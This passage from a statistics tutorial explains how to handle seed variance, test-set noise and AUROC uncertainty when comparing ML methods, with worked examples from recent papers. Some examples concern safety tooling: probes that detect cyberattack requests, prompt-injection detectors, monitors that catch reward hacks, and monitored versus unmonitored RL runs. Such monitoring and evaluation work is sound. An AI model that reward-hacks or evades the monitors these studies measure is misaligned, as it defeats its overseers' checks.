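Researchers often treat the SD as a known property of their procedure, but they estimate it from the same few runs as the mean. If results are normally distributed with true SD σ, the quantity (*n* − 1)*s*²/σ² follows a chi-squared distribution with *n* − 1 degrees of freedom. A 95% interval for σ then runs from

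$$s\sqrt{\frac{n-1}{\chi^2_{0.975}}} \quad \text{to} \quad s\sqrt{\frac{n-1}{\chi^2_{0.025}}},$$

where the two χ² values are the points below which 97.5% and 2.5% of that distribution lie. The table gives this interval as a multiple of the observed SD. It also gives the margin around a single mean, and the gap between two means at which a two-sided t-test reaches *p* = 0.05 if both arms have the same true SD.

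| Runs per arm | 95% margin around one mean, in SDs | 95% interval for the true SD, as a multiple of the observed SD | Gap between two means at *p* = 0.05, in SDs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | ±2.48 | 0.52 to 6.3 | 2.27 |
| 5 | ±1.24 | 0.60 to 2.9 | 1.46 |
| 10 | ±0.72 | 0.69 to 1.8 | 0.94 |
| 20 | ±0.47 | 0.76 to 1.5 | 0.64 |

An AUROC SD of 0.01 over three runs is compatible with a true SD between 0.005 and 0.063. A difference of 0.03 between two training runs would be remarkable if the true SD were 0.005, but ordinary if it were 0.063. Even with 20 runs, the upper end of the interval for the SD is about twice the lower end.

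Three runs are also too few to show that one procedure is steadier than another. If two arms of three runs each have the same true SD, one observed SD will be at least three times the other in one experiment out of five. In *Below the Noise Floor*, Sumit, Ul Haque and Sadeque (2026) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model to choose the right software function for a healthcare request. They compared plain supervised training with several forms of distillation, in which the small model also learns from a larger model's answers. Two of the distillation methods had accuracy SDs of 2.8 and 3.9 points over four runs, against 4.8 points over six runs for plain training. The paper describes these two methods as more stable, but differences that small could easily be chance.

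*Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) includes the same warning about its own figures, because it also estimates the variance between seeds from three runs. The paper audits tests for sparse autoencoders, which break a model's activations into separate features. It compares several variants, each trained with three seeds, on 34 measures. The same variant came first with every seed on only nine of those measures.

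### Error bars that do not touch

Many readers judge a comparison by whether the error bars overlap, but overlap is an unreliable guide to significance. With equal SDs, bars of one SD stop overlapping when the means are two SDs apart. At three runs per arm, the means must differ by 2.27 SDs to be significant at the 5% level, so a difference can fall short of significance even when the bars don't overlap. At five or more runs per arm, a difference can be significant even when they do.

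*Search-E1* (Liang, Ma and Chen, 2026) has a result almost exactly on this line. It trained Qwen2.5-3B to answer questions with a search engine, alternating GRPO with a stage in which the model learns from its own successful searches. Mean accuracy over three seeds was 0.440 (SD 0.006), compared with 0.426 (SD 0.007) for GRPO alone. The first bar reaches down to 0.434 and the second reaches up to 0.433, so they narrowly avoid overlapping. The gap is 2.15 times the pooled SD (the square root of the average of the two variances), which gives *p* = 0.058.

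Liang and colleagues call the difference consistent, but say they don't present it as the result of a formal test, because three seeds are a small sample. They also warn readers about Bamboogle, a test set of only 125 questions, where the two methods differed by 0.008 and the SDs were about three times as large.

*IG-Search* (2026), an earlier paper with the same three lead authors, uses the overlap rule to compare two ways of training a search model, again with three seeds each. It takes the lack of overlap on four benchmarks as confirmation of statistical significance. On three of them, the gaps are about 3.4 to 3.6 pooled SDs, and the conclusion holds. On the fourth, 2WikiMultihopQA, the scores are 0.393 and 0.415 with SDs of 0.011 and 0.009, which gives a gap of 2.19 pooled SDs and a *p* of about 0.055. The difference between 0.055 and 0.05 hardly matters in itself, but it shows that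 bars can fail to overlap when the result is not significant at the 0.05 level.

*IG-Search* also reports a paired t-test over seven benchmarks, with *p* < 0.01. The same three models per method produced all seven averages, so this test has the same limitation as the one on averages of 30 scores in the 2025 monitoring study. When runs are the unit, the methods' averages over all benchmarks still differ by 3.75 pooled SDs, with a *p* of about 0.01.

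A fixed threshold is safer than judging by eye, if it suits the number of runs. *A shape-similarity latent space for fluid interfaces* (2026), a paper on modelling droplets, uses three seeds per model and counts a difference as significant only if it exceeds twice the pooled SD. Several conclusions that looked decisive with one seed did not meet this threshold, and the paper reports them as null results. The rule is slightly lenient, because a gap of exactly two SDs with three runs per arm gives *p* = 0.07. The paper rightly adds that three seeds can rule out only a large effect.

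The same caution applies when a result changes sign. Sumit and colleagues first found that adding descriptions of the available functions to the prompt raised accuracy by 3.78 points. That comparison used one run per arm and different test questions. With the same questions and three seeds per arm, descriptions lowered accuracy by 2.70 points, which Sumit and colleagues describe as a reversal. But the two arms had SDs of 6.3 and 10.9 points, so the gap is 0.3 pooled SDs. The 95% interval for the effect runs from a loss of about 23 points to a gain of about 17. The second experiment therefore leaves no evidence that descriptions either raise or lower accuracy.

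Bars of one standard error are shorter still. With three runs per arm, they stop overlapping at a gap of only 1.15 SDs, about half the gap needed for significance. Under the conference checklist attached to *Sparse Attention as Compact Kernel Regression* (2026), authors should therefore make clear whether a bar shows the SD or the standard error. The checklist also discourages symmetric bars that extend into impossible values, such as negative error rates.

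### Runs in two clusters

A mean can fall between two clusters of runs, as it did in *hacktrace*. With one of Sumit and colleagues' distillation methods, three seeds averaged 57.1% accuracy, with an SD of 48.7 points. One model scored 0.9% because it stopped writing before it named a function, and the other two averaged about 85%.

Another of their methods gave 31.5%, 48.7%, 62.2%, 81.1% and 82.0%. Sumit and colleagues describe these results as two clusters and count the first two as collapsed, using a cutoff of 55%. The split is less clear from the scores themselves, which are spread widely and have no especially large gap at the cutoff. Readers can judge this only because the paper prints all five scores.

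A few runs are rarely enough to settle whether results form two clusters. Sahu and Pandey applied Hartigan's dip test, which measures how far a set of results departs from having a single peak, to the Indeed task and got *p* = 0.38 with five runs and 0.07 with ten. They treat the second value as a rejection of a single peak, although it is above the usual 0.05 threshold. A model with two clusters fit the ten runs better than a model with one, placing 40% of runs near a rate of 0.09 and 60% near 0.80. Two clusters are therefore likely, but their sizes are very uncertain.

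Sahu and Pandey recommend replacing the mean with the interquartile mean, which drops the lowest and highest quarters of the runs and averages the rest. For the Indeed task it is 0.56, with a 95% interval of 0.19 to 0.81. The interquartile mean protects against one extreme run, but it doesn't help when the runs form two clusters of similar size. Here, 0.56 lies in the gap between the clusters, as does the ordinary mean. Reporting where the clusters lie and how many runs fell into each is more informative, with an exact interval for the count like those for the number of runs that hacked.

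Even when a few runs split cleanly into low and high results, the proportions can be wrong. *Self-Cleaning and Captured Anyway* (2026) follows errors in a memory that an agent writes for itself. The first 15 runs, from three seeds, gave eight low results, seven high ones and none in between. Another 220 runs, from 44 new seeds, gave 39 low, 173 high and 8 in between, so the share of low results fell from 53% to 18%. Runs that shared a seed tended to end alike, and the paper counts the first 15 as about four independent observations. Three seeds were too few to show this resemblance. The share of variation due to the seed, which appears to be what the paper is estimating, came out at 2.0% with three seeds, 68.8% with nine and 67.6% with 53.

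The mean and SD can also mislead when the results form a single cluster with a long tail. *Measuring Deep Learning Performance* (2026) reports heavily skewed results over repeated runs on two tasks, and warns that an average of fewer than ten runs can make the wrong model look superior. If one run in 20 fails badly, a set of five runs has a 77% chance of containing no failures, and the mean and SD will then look better than they should.

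### AUROC close to 1

AUROC is often skewed because it cannot go above 1. Suppose five training runs give AUROCs of 0.999, 0.998, 0.995, 0.990 and 0.950. The mean is 0.986, the SD is 0.021, and the usual 95% interval runs from 0.961 to 1.012.

The logit scale avoids impossible limits. It replaces each AUROC *a* with

$$\operatorname{logit}(a) = \log\frac{a}{1-a},$$

which can take any value. Near 1, equal steps on this scale multiply the distance from a perfect score by the same factor, so going from 0.98 to 0.99 counts for about as much as going from 0.998 to 0.999. The five logits are 6.91, 6.21, 5.29, 4.60 and 2.94, with a mean of 5.19 and an SD of 1.53. The t-interval for their mean runs from 3.29 to 7.09. Converting the limits back with *a* = 1/(1 + e^−logit) gives an AUROC interval of 0.964 to 0.999.

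The centre of that interval is 0.994, higher than the ordinary mean of 0.986, because it describes a typical run. Someone who cares about the average over many runs still needs the ordinary mean. The method also fails if a run reaches exactly 1, because the logit of 1 is infinite, and runs that form two clusters still form two clusters after the logit transform.

Reporting the result of every run is the best precaution against all of these problems, and five results fit on one line. A reader can then work out whether an SD was calculated by dividing by n or n − 1, see a cluster or a tail, and recalculate the interval on another scale. If both arms share seeds, listing the results by seed also allows a paired comparison. A mean and an SD are still useful for a quick overview, but a reader cannot recover the individual results from them.

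### The best seed

The largest of several random results is usually well above their average, and the distance grows with the number of tries. For *n* independent draws from a normal distribution, the largest lies on average this far above the mean:

| Number of runs | Average position of the best run, in SDs above the mean |
|---|---|
| 3 | 0.85 |
| 5 | 1.16 |
| 10 | 1.54 |
| 100 | 2.51 |

*Sparse Attention as Compact Kernel Regression* reports the best of three seeds for each method as well as the average. A best score can be useful, but it depends on the number of seeds tried as well as on the method. If a researcher tries ten seeds for a new probe and three for the old one, and reports the best of each, the new probe will score about 0.7 SDs higher on average even if the two are equally good.

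Choosing a seed is legitimate if the aim is to obtain one good probe and fresh data then measure its quality. A researcher can score every seed on validation data, keep the best, and report its score on separate test data. If validation and test scores are jointly normal with correlation ρ across seeds, the expected gain on the test is

$$\rho \times e_n \times \sigma_{\text{test}},$$

where *e*ₙ is the figure from the table and σ_test is the SD of test scores between seeds. If ρ is 0, the chosen seed does no better on the test than a random one, although its validation score looks excellent. If ρ is 1, the whole gain carries over.

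In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) built probes to detect requests to Gemini 2.5 Flash for help with cyberattacks. They trained each probe design with 100 seeds and kept the probe with the lowest validation loss, a weighted average of missed attacks and false alarms. They then reported that probe's loss on separate test data, which also contained kinds of prompts absent from the validation data, such as very long ones.

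The chosen seed had a lower test loss than the seed in the middle of the validation ranking, by 0.008 on average over ten designs. The median reduction was only 0.003, because two unstable designs had the largest reductions. For one design, the test loss rose from 0.084 to 0.086. The seed that did best on the test data would have lowered the loss by about 0.021 on average, so choosing by validation achieved roughly a third of the possible reduction. Under the formula above, that suggests a ρ of about a third, though the normal assumption is doubtful and the two unstable designs dominate the averages.

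Kramár and colleagues conclude that a probe's design matters more than its seed. The best design and a simple linear probe differed in test loss by about 0.04. They describe this difference as more than 13 times the gain from choosing a seed. That is true of the median gain, but the difference is only about five times the average gain, which still supports their conclusion.

They also measured AUROC on nine public datasets, this time choosing the best seed on the test data. The best of 100 seeds beat the median seed by 0.011 on average. Since the best of 100 normal draws lies on average 2.51 SDs above the mean, a gain of 0.011 suggests a seed SD of about 0.004. That is near the low end of the 0.003 to 0.014 range that Gulati and Wunder found when they refitted their probes. For a probe with an SD of 0.014, choosing the best of 100 seeds on the test data would add about 0.035 to the published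 AUROC.

Kramár and colleagues' comparison of probes with language models gives 95% intervals that account for choosing the seed with the best validation loss. For each probe design, they fitted a smooth distribution to the 100 pairs of validation and test losses, with the test losses on the logit scale. They drew 100 artificial seeds from this distribution, picked the one with the best validation loss and recorded its test loss. They repeated the draw and selection 20,000 times and used the middle 95% of the recorded losses as the interval. The smoothing is necessary because plain resampling from the original 100 seeds would include the original winner in about 63% of the repetitions and choose it again each time.

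Such an interval shows how much the published loss would change if someone trained another 100 probes and again kept the best. It does not predict the loss from training one probe, which can be very different if the design is unstable. One design had a test loss of 0.076 with its median seed and 0.045 with its chosen seed, so a team that trains it once should expect a loss much closer to 0.076. The interval also leaves out any variation from changing the training data, the test data or Gemini itself.

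Kramár and colleagues ran each language model they compared with the probes once, without random sampling, so its interval covers only the uncertainty from a finite test set. The probes' intervals cover only the variation between seeds. One chart shows both kinds of interval side by side, but checking whether they overlap does not test whether a probe beats a language model.

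## How do seed noise and test-set noise combine in a difference between two AUROCs?

The difference between two AUROCs usually includes both seed noise and test-set noise. Another seed would produce a different probe, and another sample of test examples would give the same probe a different score. Extra seeds cannot remove test-set noise, so a team should estimate that noise before adding training runs.

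### The error from a finite test set

Hanley and McNeil (1982), in *The Meaning and Use of the Area under a Receiver Operating Characteristic*, gave a formula for the standard error of an AUROC. It needs only the AUROC itself, *A*, and the numbers of positive and negative examples, *n*₊ and *n*₋:

$$\mathrm{SE}^2 = \frac{A(1-A) + (n_+-1)(Q_1-A^2) + (n_--1)(Q_2-A^2)}{n_+\,n_-},$$

$$Q_1 = \frac{A}{2-A}, \qquad Q_2 = \frac{2A^2}{1+A}.$$

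*Q*₁ is the probability that two random positives both score higher than one random negative. *Q*₂ is the probability that one random positive scores higher than two random negatives. The formula includes them because the pairs used to compute an AUROC share examples, so they aren't independent. With 100 positives and 100 negatives there are 10,000 pairs, and a single positive with an unusually low score can be ranked wrongly in up to 100 of them. Treating the pairs as independent would understate the standard error, giving only 0.003 at an AUROC of 0.90.

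At 0.90, *Q*₁ is 0.818 and *Q*₂ is 0.853, so the standard error with 100 examples of each kind is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.09 + 99 \times 0.0082 + 99 \times 0.0426}{10{,}000}} \approx 0.023.$$

With 1,000 positives and 1,000 negatives, the standard error is 0.007. On the smaller test set, the 95% interval runs from about 0.86 to 0.94, which is wider than most of the differences between probes that researchers argue about in papers.

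The size of the rarer class limits the precision. A test set of 50 reward hacks and 1,950 ordinary answers gives a standard error of 0.029, and adding more ordinary answers would hardly reduce it. A test set with 100 of each gives a smaller standard error with a tenth as many examples.

The expressions for *Q*₁ and *Q*₂ assume that the score distribution has a particular shape. This makes the formula useful for planning, before any scores exist. Once there are scores, it is better to use a method that works from them directly. The most common is from *Comparing the areas under two or more correlated receiver operating characteristic curves* (DeLong, DeLong and Clarke-Pearson, 1988), and it is the default in the *roctab* command of the statistics package Stata.

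### Two probes on the same examples

DeLong's method gives every test example a value of its own. For a positive, the value is the share of negatives that score below it. For a negative, it is the share of positives that score above it. The average over the positives equals the AUROC, and so does the average over the negatives. If *a* stands for the positives' values and *b* for the negatives', the squared standard error is

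$$\mathrm{SE}^2 = \frac{\operatorname{var}(a)}{n_+} + \frac{\operatorname{var}(b)}{n_-}.$$

Comparing two probes on the same test set means subtracting one probe's value from the other's for each example and putting the variances of these differences into the same formula. Suppose one probe gives three positives the values 1.00, 0.90 and 0.40, and another gives them 1.00, 0.95 and 0.50. Each probe's values have an SD of about 0.3, because the third example is hard for both. The differences are 0, 0.05 and 0.10, with an SD of only 0.05. A test set with many such hard examples would lower both AUROCs but barely change their difference.

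The gain depends on the correlation *r* between the two test-set errors:

$$\mathrm{SE}_{\text{diff}}^2 = \mathrm{SE}_1^2 + \mathrm{SE}_2^2 - 2r\,\mathrm{SE}_1\mathrm{SE}_2.$$

Two probes with AUROCs of 0.90 and 0.92, each tested on 100 examples of each class, have standard errors of 0.0226 and 0.0203. If the probes have separate test sets, *r* is zero and the standard error of the difference is 0.030. A shared test set with *r* = 0.6 lowers it to 0.019. Separate test sets would have to be about two and a half times as large to give the same standard error.

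*A method of comparing the areas under receiver operating characteristic curves* (1983) had already made this correction for two diagnostic tests on the same patients. It assumes bell-shaped distributions and uses a table to convert the correlation between the two sets of ratings into a correlation between the AUROCs. DeLong's method estimates the correlation directly from the data.

All of these formulas treat the two probes as fixed. A small *p* from DeLong's test is evidence that one particular probe ranks new examples better than the other. It doesn't show whether the same training recipe would again produce the better probe with a new seed.

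### Adding the seeds

Suppose a team trains each of two kinds of probe with *K* seeds, scores all the probes on one test set, and takes the difference between the two average AUROCs. The variance of that difference has three parts:

$$\operatorname{Var}(\bar D) = \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{seed}}}{K} + \sigma^2_{\text{test}} + \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{int}}}{K}.$$

The seed term, σ²_seed, is the variation that would remain on an infinitely large test set, because some seeds produce better probes than others. The test-set term, σ²_test, arises because the sampled examples may happen to suit one kind of probe, whatever the seed. The interaction term, σ²_int, arises because different seeds do well on different examples. Both σ²_test and σ²_int shrink roughly in inverse proportion to the size of the test set. σ²_test is the only term not divided by *K*, so adding seeds cannot reduce it.

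When a team scores several seeds on one test set, the seed term and the interaction both make the AUROCs differ, so the team can't separate them. The square of an ordinary seed SD already includes both, so adding a separate interaction term would count the interaction twice. It doesn't include the test-set term, because every seed is scored on the same examples.

For an illustration, let the AUROCs be 0.90 and 0.92, and let the seed SD be 0.014 in each arm, the largest value that Gulati and Wunder measured when they refitted probes. If the arms don't share seeds, five seeds per arm contribute

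$$\frac{0.014^2 + 0.014^2}{5} = 0.000078.$$

With 100 examples of each kind and a correlation of 0.6, the test-set variance is 0.0193², or 0.000372. Adding the seed variance gives 0.000451. The square root of that is 0.0212, and multiplying by 1.96 gives a 95% interval of about 0.042 either side of the observed difference. More than four fifths of the variance comes from the test set.

The same calculation for other designs gives these half-widths:

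| Seeds per arm | Positives and negatives | Half-width with multiplier 1.96 | Half-width with a multiplier for few seeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 100 + 100 | 0.042 | 0.042 |
| 10 | 100 + 100 | 0.040 | 0.040 |
| Unlimited | 100 + 100 | 0.038 | 0.038 |
| 3 | 1,000 + 1,000 | 0.025 | 0.031 |
| 5 | 1,000 + 1,000 | 0.021 | 0.023 |
| 10 | 1,000 + 1,000 | 0.017 | 0.017 |
| Unlimited | 1,000 + 1,000 | 0.012 | 0.012 |

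On the small test set, going from five to ten seeds barely narrows the interval, and no number of seeds could establish a difference of 0.02. Using ten times as many test examples would halve the interval's width. With the larger test set, the number of seeds limits precision, and going from five to ten moves the lower end of the interval from just below zero to just above it.

The last column accounts for the imprecision of an SD estimated from only a few seeds. It uses the Welch–Satterthwaite formula, which also sets the multiplier in Welch's t-test and weights each source of variance by how well the data determine it. With five seeds and the small test set, most of the variance comes from the test set and is well estimated, so the multiplier stays close to 2. With three seeds and the large test set, most of the variance comes from the seeds, and the multiplier rises to about 2.4.

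The Hanley–McNeil error of a single probe also contains some of the interaction, so these intervals are slightly too wide. More importantly, retraining the language model may give a seed SD several times larger than 0.014, which would make additional seeds more useful.

### Which kind of noise is larger?

The choice of test set matters when a benchmark has only 30 questions. In *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025) ran nine language models 20 times each on three sets of mathematics problems. AIME'24 had 30 problems and AMC'23 had 40, so one more correct answer raised the score by 3.3 percentage points on the first and 2.5 on the second. They report standard deviations of 5 to 15 points between runs. The seeds controlled only how an unchanged model sampled its answers, so none of this variation came from training.

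The upper end of that range is doubtful. The SD of a score over 30 independently sampled answers can't exceed √(0.25/30), or 9.1 points. The 15 points are probably the gap between the highest and lowest runs, as a caption in the paper suggests. Even an SD of 5 points is larger than many published improvements, though. Hochlehnert and colleagues found that the gains of several recent 1.5-billion-parameter models lay within the run-to-run variation of the model they started from.

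They recommend averaging at least ten runs, which removes most of the sampling noise but none of the error from having only 30 problems. A model that always solved the same nine problems and never the other 21 would score 30% in every run, with an SD of zero. That 30% would still have a standard error of √(0.3 × 0.7/30), or 8.4 points, as an estimate of the model's success on competition problems in general.

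The finite test set also makes equally good training runs score differently. Jordan (2024), in *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with Respect to Test Sets*, trained an image classifier 60,000 times on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. Accuracy on the 10,000 test images had an SD of 0.149 points across runs. When Jordan split the test images into two halves, the quarter of runs that did best on one half beat the average on the other by only 0.02 points, so their good scores were almost entirely luck with particular images.

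Runs tend to make their mistakes independently from one image to the next. One test image was classified correctly by 36.2% of the runs and another by 60.7%. If the two outcomes were independent, 21.97% of runs should get both right, and 21.83% did. A run that happens to be right on many borderline images gets a high score without being a better classifier.

This makes it possible to estimate how much the runs would differ on an unlimited supply of images. Let *e*ᵢ be 1 if a run gets example *i* wrong and 0 otherwise. Jordan's estimate is

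$$\hat\sigma^2 = \frac{n}{n-1}\left(\operatorname{Var}(\text{test error}) - \frac{1}{n^2}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\operatorname{Var}(e_i)\right),$$

where *n* is the number of test examples and the variances are across runs. The sum is what independent mistakes would produce, and whatever remains reflects real differences in quality. For CIFAR-10, the remaining SD was 0.033 points. In the terms used above, about 95% of the variance between runs was interaction.

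Jordan also derived a rule for classifiers with two classes. If the runs are equally good overall, and if 30% of the examples called positive by 30% of runs are positive (and likewise for other percentages), the variance in error rate between runs is about the error rate divided by 2*n*, where *n* is the number of test examples. A detector with a 10% error rate on 200 examples should therefore have a standard deviation of √(0.1/400), or 1.6 points, across seeds. The rule closely matched the observed spread in 511 two-class tasks. It doesn't apply to a linear probe with a single best solution, which gives the same answers with every seed.

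Teams still can't ignore seeds. When Jordan stopped training the image classifiers after four passes through the data instead of 64, the SD was 0.56 points, and nearly all of it remained (0.52) after correcting for test-set noise. Two sizes of BERT, an older language model, were each fine-tuned 1,000 times on one task. The correction reduced the smaller model's SD from 0.80 points to 0.21, but the larger model's only from 2.24 to 2.08. Real differences between runs were also much larger when the test images came from a different distribution than the training images. Seeds can matter in reinforcement learning too, since sampling noise explained only about 2.5% of the variance in Feng and colleagues' disclosure rates.

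Yuan and Zobel (2025), in *Performance Consistency of Learning Methods for Information Retrieval Tasks*, measured both kinds of noise on the same tasks, with test sets of about 1,000 to 1,600 examples. They estimated test-set noise by bootstrapping (resampling the test set with replacement), and the SD of the F1 score was mostly 0.015 or less. They then retrained every model with 100 seeds. The SD across seeds was above 0.075 in nine of the eleven cases with transformers, which makes the seed variance in those cases at least 25 times the usual test-set variance.

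Some of their models may have failed to train. On a task about false news, one had a recall of exactly 0.50 and an F1 of 0.40, about what a model gets by giving every example the same label. A few such failures among 100 seeds would inflate the SD considerably, and a test-set bootstrap on one successful run would not have revealed them.

### Resampling seeds and examples together

*The MultiBERTs* offers a method that handles both sources at once. *The MultiBERTs* (2021) accompanied the release of many copies of BERT that differ in their pre-training seed, and it recommends a procedure called the multi-bootstrap for comparing training methods. Applied to AUROC, it works as follows:

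1. Draw *K* seeds at random, with replacement, from the *K* that exist. Some will appear twice and others not at all.
2. Draw a new test set in the same way, taking positives and negatives separately so that their numbers stay fixed.
3. Compute the AUROC of every drawn seed on the drawn examples, average within each arm, and take the difference.
4. Repeat this several thousand times and use the middle 95% of the differences as the interval.

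All the probes in one repetition have to use the same drawn examples, to preserve the correlation between their test-set errors, as DeLong's method does. The procedure can also include another level of randomness, for instance when a team fine-tunes each pre-trained copy several times. If the test set has 24 answers to each of 20 puzzles, step 2 should draw whole puzzles, because answers to the same puzzle resemble each other.

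The multi-bootstrap makes no assumption about the distribution of the results, but it can't make up for having few seeds. Resampling five seeds produces only four fifths of the true seed variance on average, for the same reason that an SD with divisor *n* is too small, and the method doesn't widen the interval for small samples as the t multiplier does. When seed noise dominates, its interval for a mean over five seeds extends about 1.75 standard errors either side, while the t-interval extends 2.78. With three seeds, about one bootstrap repetition in nine draws the same seed three times.

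### Seeds in the role of radiologists

Medical researchers faced the same problem decades earlier. To compare two kinds of scan, they ask several radiologists to examine the same patients with both. Some radiologists are better than others, some patients are harder to diagnose, and a particular radiologist may struggle with particular patients. McNeil and Hanley (1984) reviewed ways to handle variation between readers (the radiologists), within one reader, and between cases (the patients). Multi-reader multi-case analysis, which grew out of this work, tests whether a difference would hold for other radiologists and other patients.

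A team can use the same analysis for probes by treating each seed as a reader, each test example as a patient, and the two arms as the two kinds of scan. In a common version, the Obuchowski–Rockette method, the calculation starts with the difference in AUROC between the arms for each seed. If *s*_d is the SD of these differences, the squared standard error of their mean is

$$\mathrm{SE}^2 = \frac{s_d^2}{K} + C.$$

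Here *C* is the covariance between the test-set errors of two differences that come from different seeds. It measures how much the choice of test examples moves all the differences together. DeLong's method can estimate *C* because its per-example values give a covariance for any two probes with the same test set. The team computes a covariance for each pair of seeds and averages them, then sets the average to zero if it is negative.

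This formula avoids the double counting in the worked example because the interaction is inside *s*_d, which is divided by *K*, and *C* contains only what all seeds have in common. The method also supplies a t multiplier that suits the number of readers, so it is the safer choice with three to ten seeds. The multi-bootstrap is easier to adapt to other measures, such as the share of hacks that a monitor catches at a fixed threshold.

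### Two results that look different from each side

Two recent studies show how accounting for only seed noise or only test-set noise can mislead. In *PIDS-Bench*, Shire and Kim (2026) tested detectors for prompt injection, an attack that slips instructions into the text a language model reads. Such detectors often block harmless questions about security. Shire and Kim trained a small DistilBERT-based detector with five seeds, then trained it again with the same seeds and 419 harmless prompts that resemble attacks added to the training data. On 872 harmless prompts from public collections, the average false-positive rate fell from 0.461 to 0.390.

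A bootstrap over the test prompts gave an interval of −0.084 to −0.058 for the change. But a paired t-test over the five seeds gave *p* = 0.13, which corresponds to an interval from about −0.17 to 0.03. Shire and Kim retrained the detector for each seed, so they rightly rely on the t-test, and they call the reduction suggestive. Adding the test-set error to the seed error would widen the t-test interval by only about 2%.

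The Wilcoxon test, which uses the signs and ranks of the differences, gave *p* = 0.125. With five pairs, its *p*-value can't go below 2/32, or 0.0625, so it could not have reached the 5% level even if all five seeds had improved. On harmless prompts that closely resembled the added training examples, the rate fell from 0.484 to 0.012. The t-test gave *p* = 0.0003 there, and the Wilcoxon test gave its minimum of 0.0625.

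Khanmohammadi, Miahi and colleagues (2026), in *Vision-Language Model Confidence Is Not a Property of the Answer*, have a result with the opposite pattern. Three seeds gave AUROCs of 0.520, 0.545 and 0.533, all slightly above chance. A t-test that compares these three numbers with 0.5 would give *p* = 0.045. Yet the interval over examples includes 0.5 for every seed:

| | Shire and Kim | Khanmohammadi and colleagues |
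|---|---|---|
| Result | False-positive rate changes by −0.071 | AUROCs of 0.520, 0.545 and 0.533 |
| Interval over examples | −0.084 to −0.058 | 0.483–0.557, 0.442–0.646 and 0.434–0.638 |
| No effect would be | 0 | 0.5 |
| Test over seeds | *p* = 0.13 | *p* = 0.045 |

Each seed in the AUROC result also drew new test items, 1,000 for the first value and 120 for each of the others. The small samples have standard errors of about 0.05, so test-set noise alone should have made the values differ by several hundredths, but their SD is only 0.0125. If the three samples were independent, agreement at least this close would happen about one time in nine. The small SD is therefore partly luck, and the t-test uses it without correcting for that. Weighting the three results by their precision gives 0.524, with an interval from 0.49 to 0.56, so the data are compatible with chance.

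Shire and Kim's detectors also show that an AUROC can vary little between seeds while other measures vary a lot. Their strongest detector had an AUROC of 0.9983 on the main test set, with a seed SD of 0.0004. Its best threshold on validation data ranged from 0.01 to 0.904, and its false-positive rate on the 872 harmless prompts had a seed SD of 0.05. They report an interval of 0.288 to 0.342 for that rate, calculated over examples. An interval over the five seeds would run from 0.25 to 0.38, more than twice as wide.

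### Using the same seeds in both arms

If both arms use the same *K* seeds, luck that affects both of them equally cancels in the difference. With a correlation ρ between the arms across seeds, the seed part of the variance becomes

$$\frac{\sigma_1^2 + \sigma_2^2 - 2\rho\,\sigma_1\sigma_2}{K}.$$

Comparing the two arms within each seed can help a great deal when the seed controls something both arms share. Suppose a team retrains a language model five times and fits two kinds of probe to each copy. If a copy is easy to probe, both probes will do well on it, so the team should compare the probes within each copy. The same holds if the seed selects the training examples and both probes train on the same ones.

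Pairing also halves the degrees of freedom. Two separate groups of five runs leave eight, but five paired differences leave only four, which raises the t multiplier from 2.31 to 2.78. Pairing therefore narrows the interval only if the correlation is above about 0.31. This threshold is about 0.58 with three seeds and 0.14 with ten. Teams should choose between the paired and unpaired analyses before they see the results, so that they can't pick whichever gives the smaller *p*.

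Shire and Kim's results suggest that using the same seeds in both arms can fail to reduce the noise in their difference. The false-positive rate had a seed SD of 0.064 before the extra training examples and 0.055 after. If the two arms were uncorrelated, the differences would have an SD of √(0.064² + 0.055²), or 0.084. Working backwards from the paired test's *p* = 0.13 also gives 0.084, so the correlation was close to zero. An unpaired test would have given a slightly lower *p* of about 0.10. One likely reason for the low correlation is that the added examples made the training set longer. Shuffling a longer list with the same seed produces a different order, so the paired runs had little of their randomness in common.

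Separate random-number generators for the data order, the starting weights and the sampling of answers can prevent some of this, because a change in one part of the program then doesn't shift the random numbers in the others. In reinforcement learning, however, the correlation between a monitored run and an unmonitored one with the same seed may still be small, because the runs can diverge as Feng and colleagues' did. Some correlation may remain, since the two runs can still see the problems in the same order. With ten pairs, a team can estimate the correlation only roughly. The 95% interval around an observed correlation of zero extends from about −0.63 to 0.63.

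Sharing test examples is more dependable, because the texts stay the same however far the two models have diverged. The team has to score both arms on one fixed set of texts. If each model writes its own answers, the arms share only the prompts, and their test-set errors will usually be less correlated.

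## How many seeds are enough?

The number of seeds an experiment needs depends on how large a difference it should detect, relative to the standard deviation (SD) across seeds. Detecting a difference of two SDs takes about six runs per arm, and detecting a quarter of an SD takes about 250. A team therefore needs a rough estimate of its SD before it can judge whether five runs are enough.

### The power formula

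Suppose each arm has *n* runs and the same seed SD, σ. The difference between the two means has a standard error of σ√(2/*n*). The difference is significant at the 5% level if it is more than 1.96 standard errors from zero.

The observed difference varies around the true difference, Δ. If Δ is exactly 1.96 standard errors, half of all experiments will land below the threshold and miss it. For 80% of experiments to succeed, Δ has to lie another 0.84 standard errors above the threshold, since 80% of a normal distribution lies above the point 0.84 SDs below its mean:

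$$\Delta = (1.96 + 0.84)\,\sigma\sqrt{\frac{2}{n}}.$$

Solving for *n* gives the number of seeds per arm:

$$n = 2\,(z_{\text{significance}} + z_{\text{power}})^2\left(\frac{\sigma}{\Delta}\right)^2 \approx 16\left(\frac{\sigma}{\Delta}\right)^2.$$

The 80% is the experiment's power, the probability that it detects a difference of the stated size if one exists. Raising the power to 90% changes the 16 to 21. Detecting a difference half as large takes four times as many seeds.

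For AUROC, the formula gives these numbers:

| Seed SD | Difference to detect | Seeds per arm by the formula | Seeds per arm for a t-test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.02 | 4 | 6 |
| 0.02 | 0.02 | 16 | 17 |
| 0.05 | 0.02 | 99 | 100 |
| 0.20 | 0.05 | 252 | 253 |

The last column is larger because a t-test estimates the SD from the same few runs. This matters only for small experiments. In the first row, four seeds per arm give about 65% power and five give 79%. Adding one run per arm to the formula's answer, or two if that answer is below about five, is usually enough.

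Refitting a probe on one model typically gives an SD of 0.01, and Cho and colleagues found an SD of 0.20 when they moved probes to another dataset. Nobody has a reliable figure for copies of a model retrained by reinforcement learning, so any of these rows could apply to them.

The table assumes that test-set noise is negligible, which is often false for differences this small. If the test set contributes a standard error of τ to the difference, the formula becomes

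$$n = \frac{2\sigma^2}{\Delta^2/7.85 - \tau^2},$$

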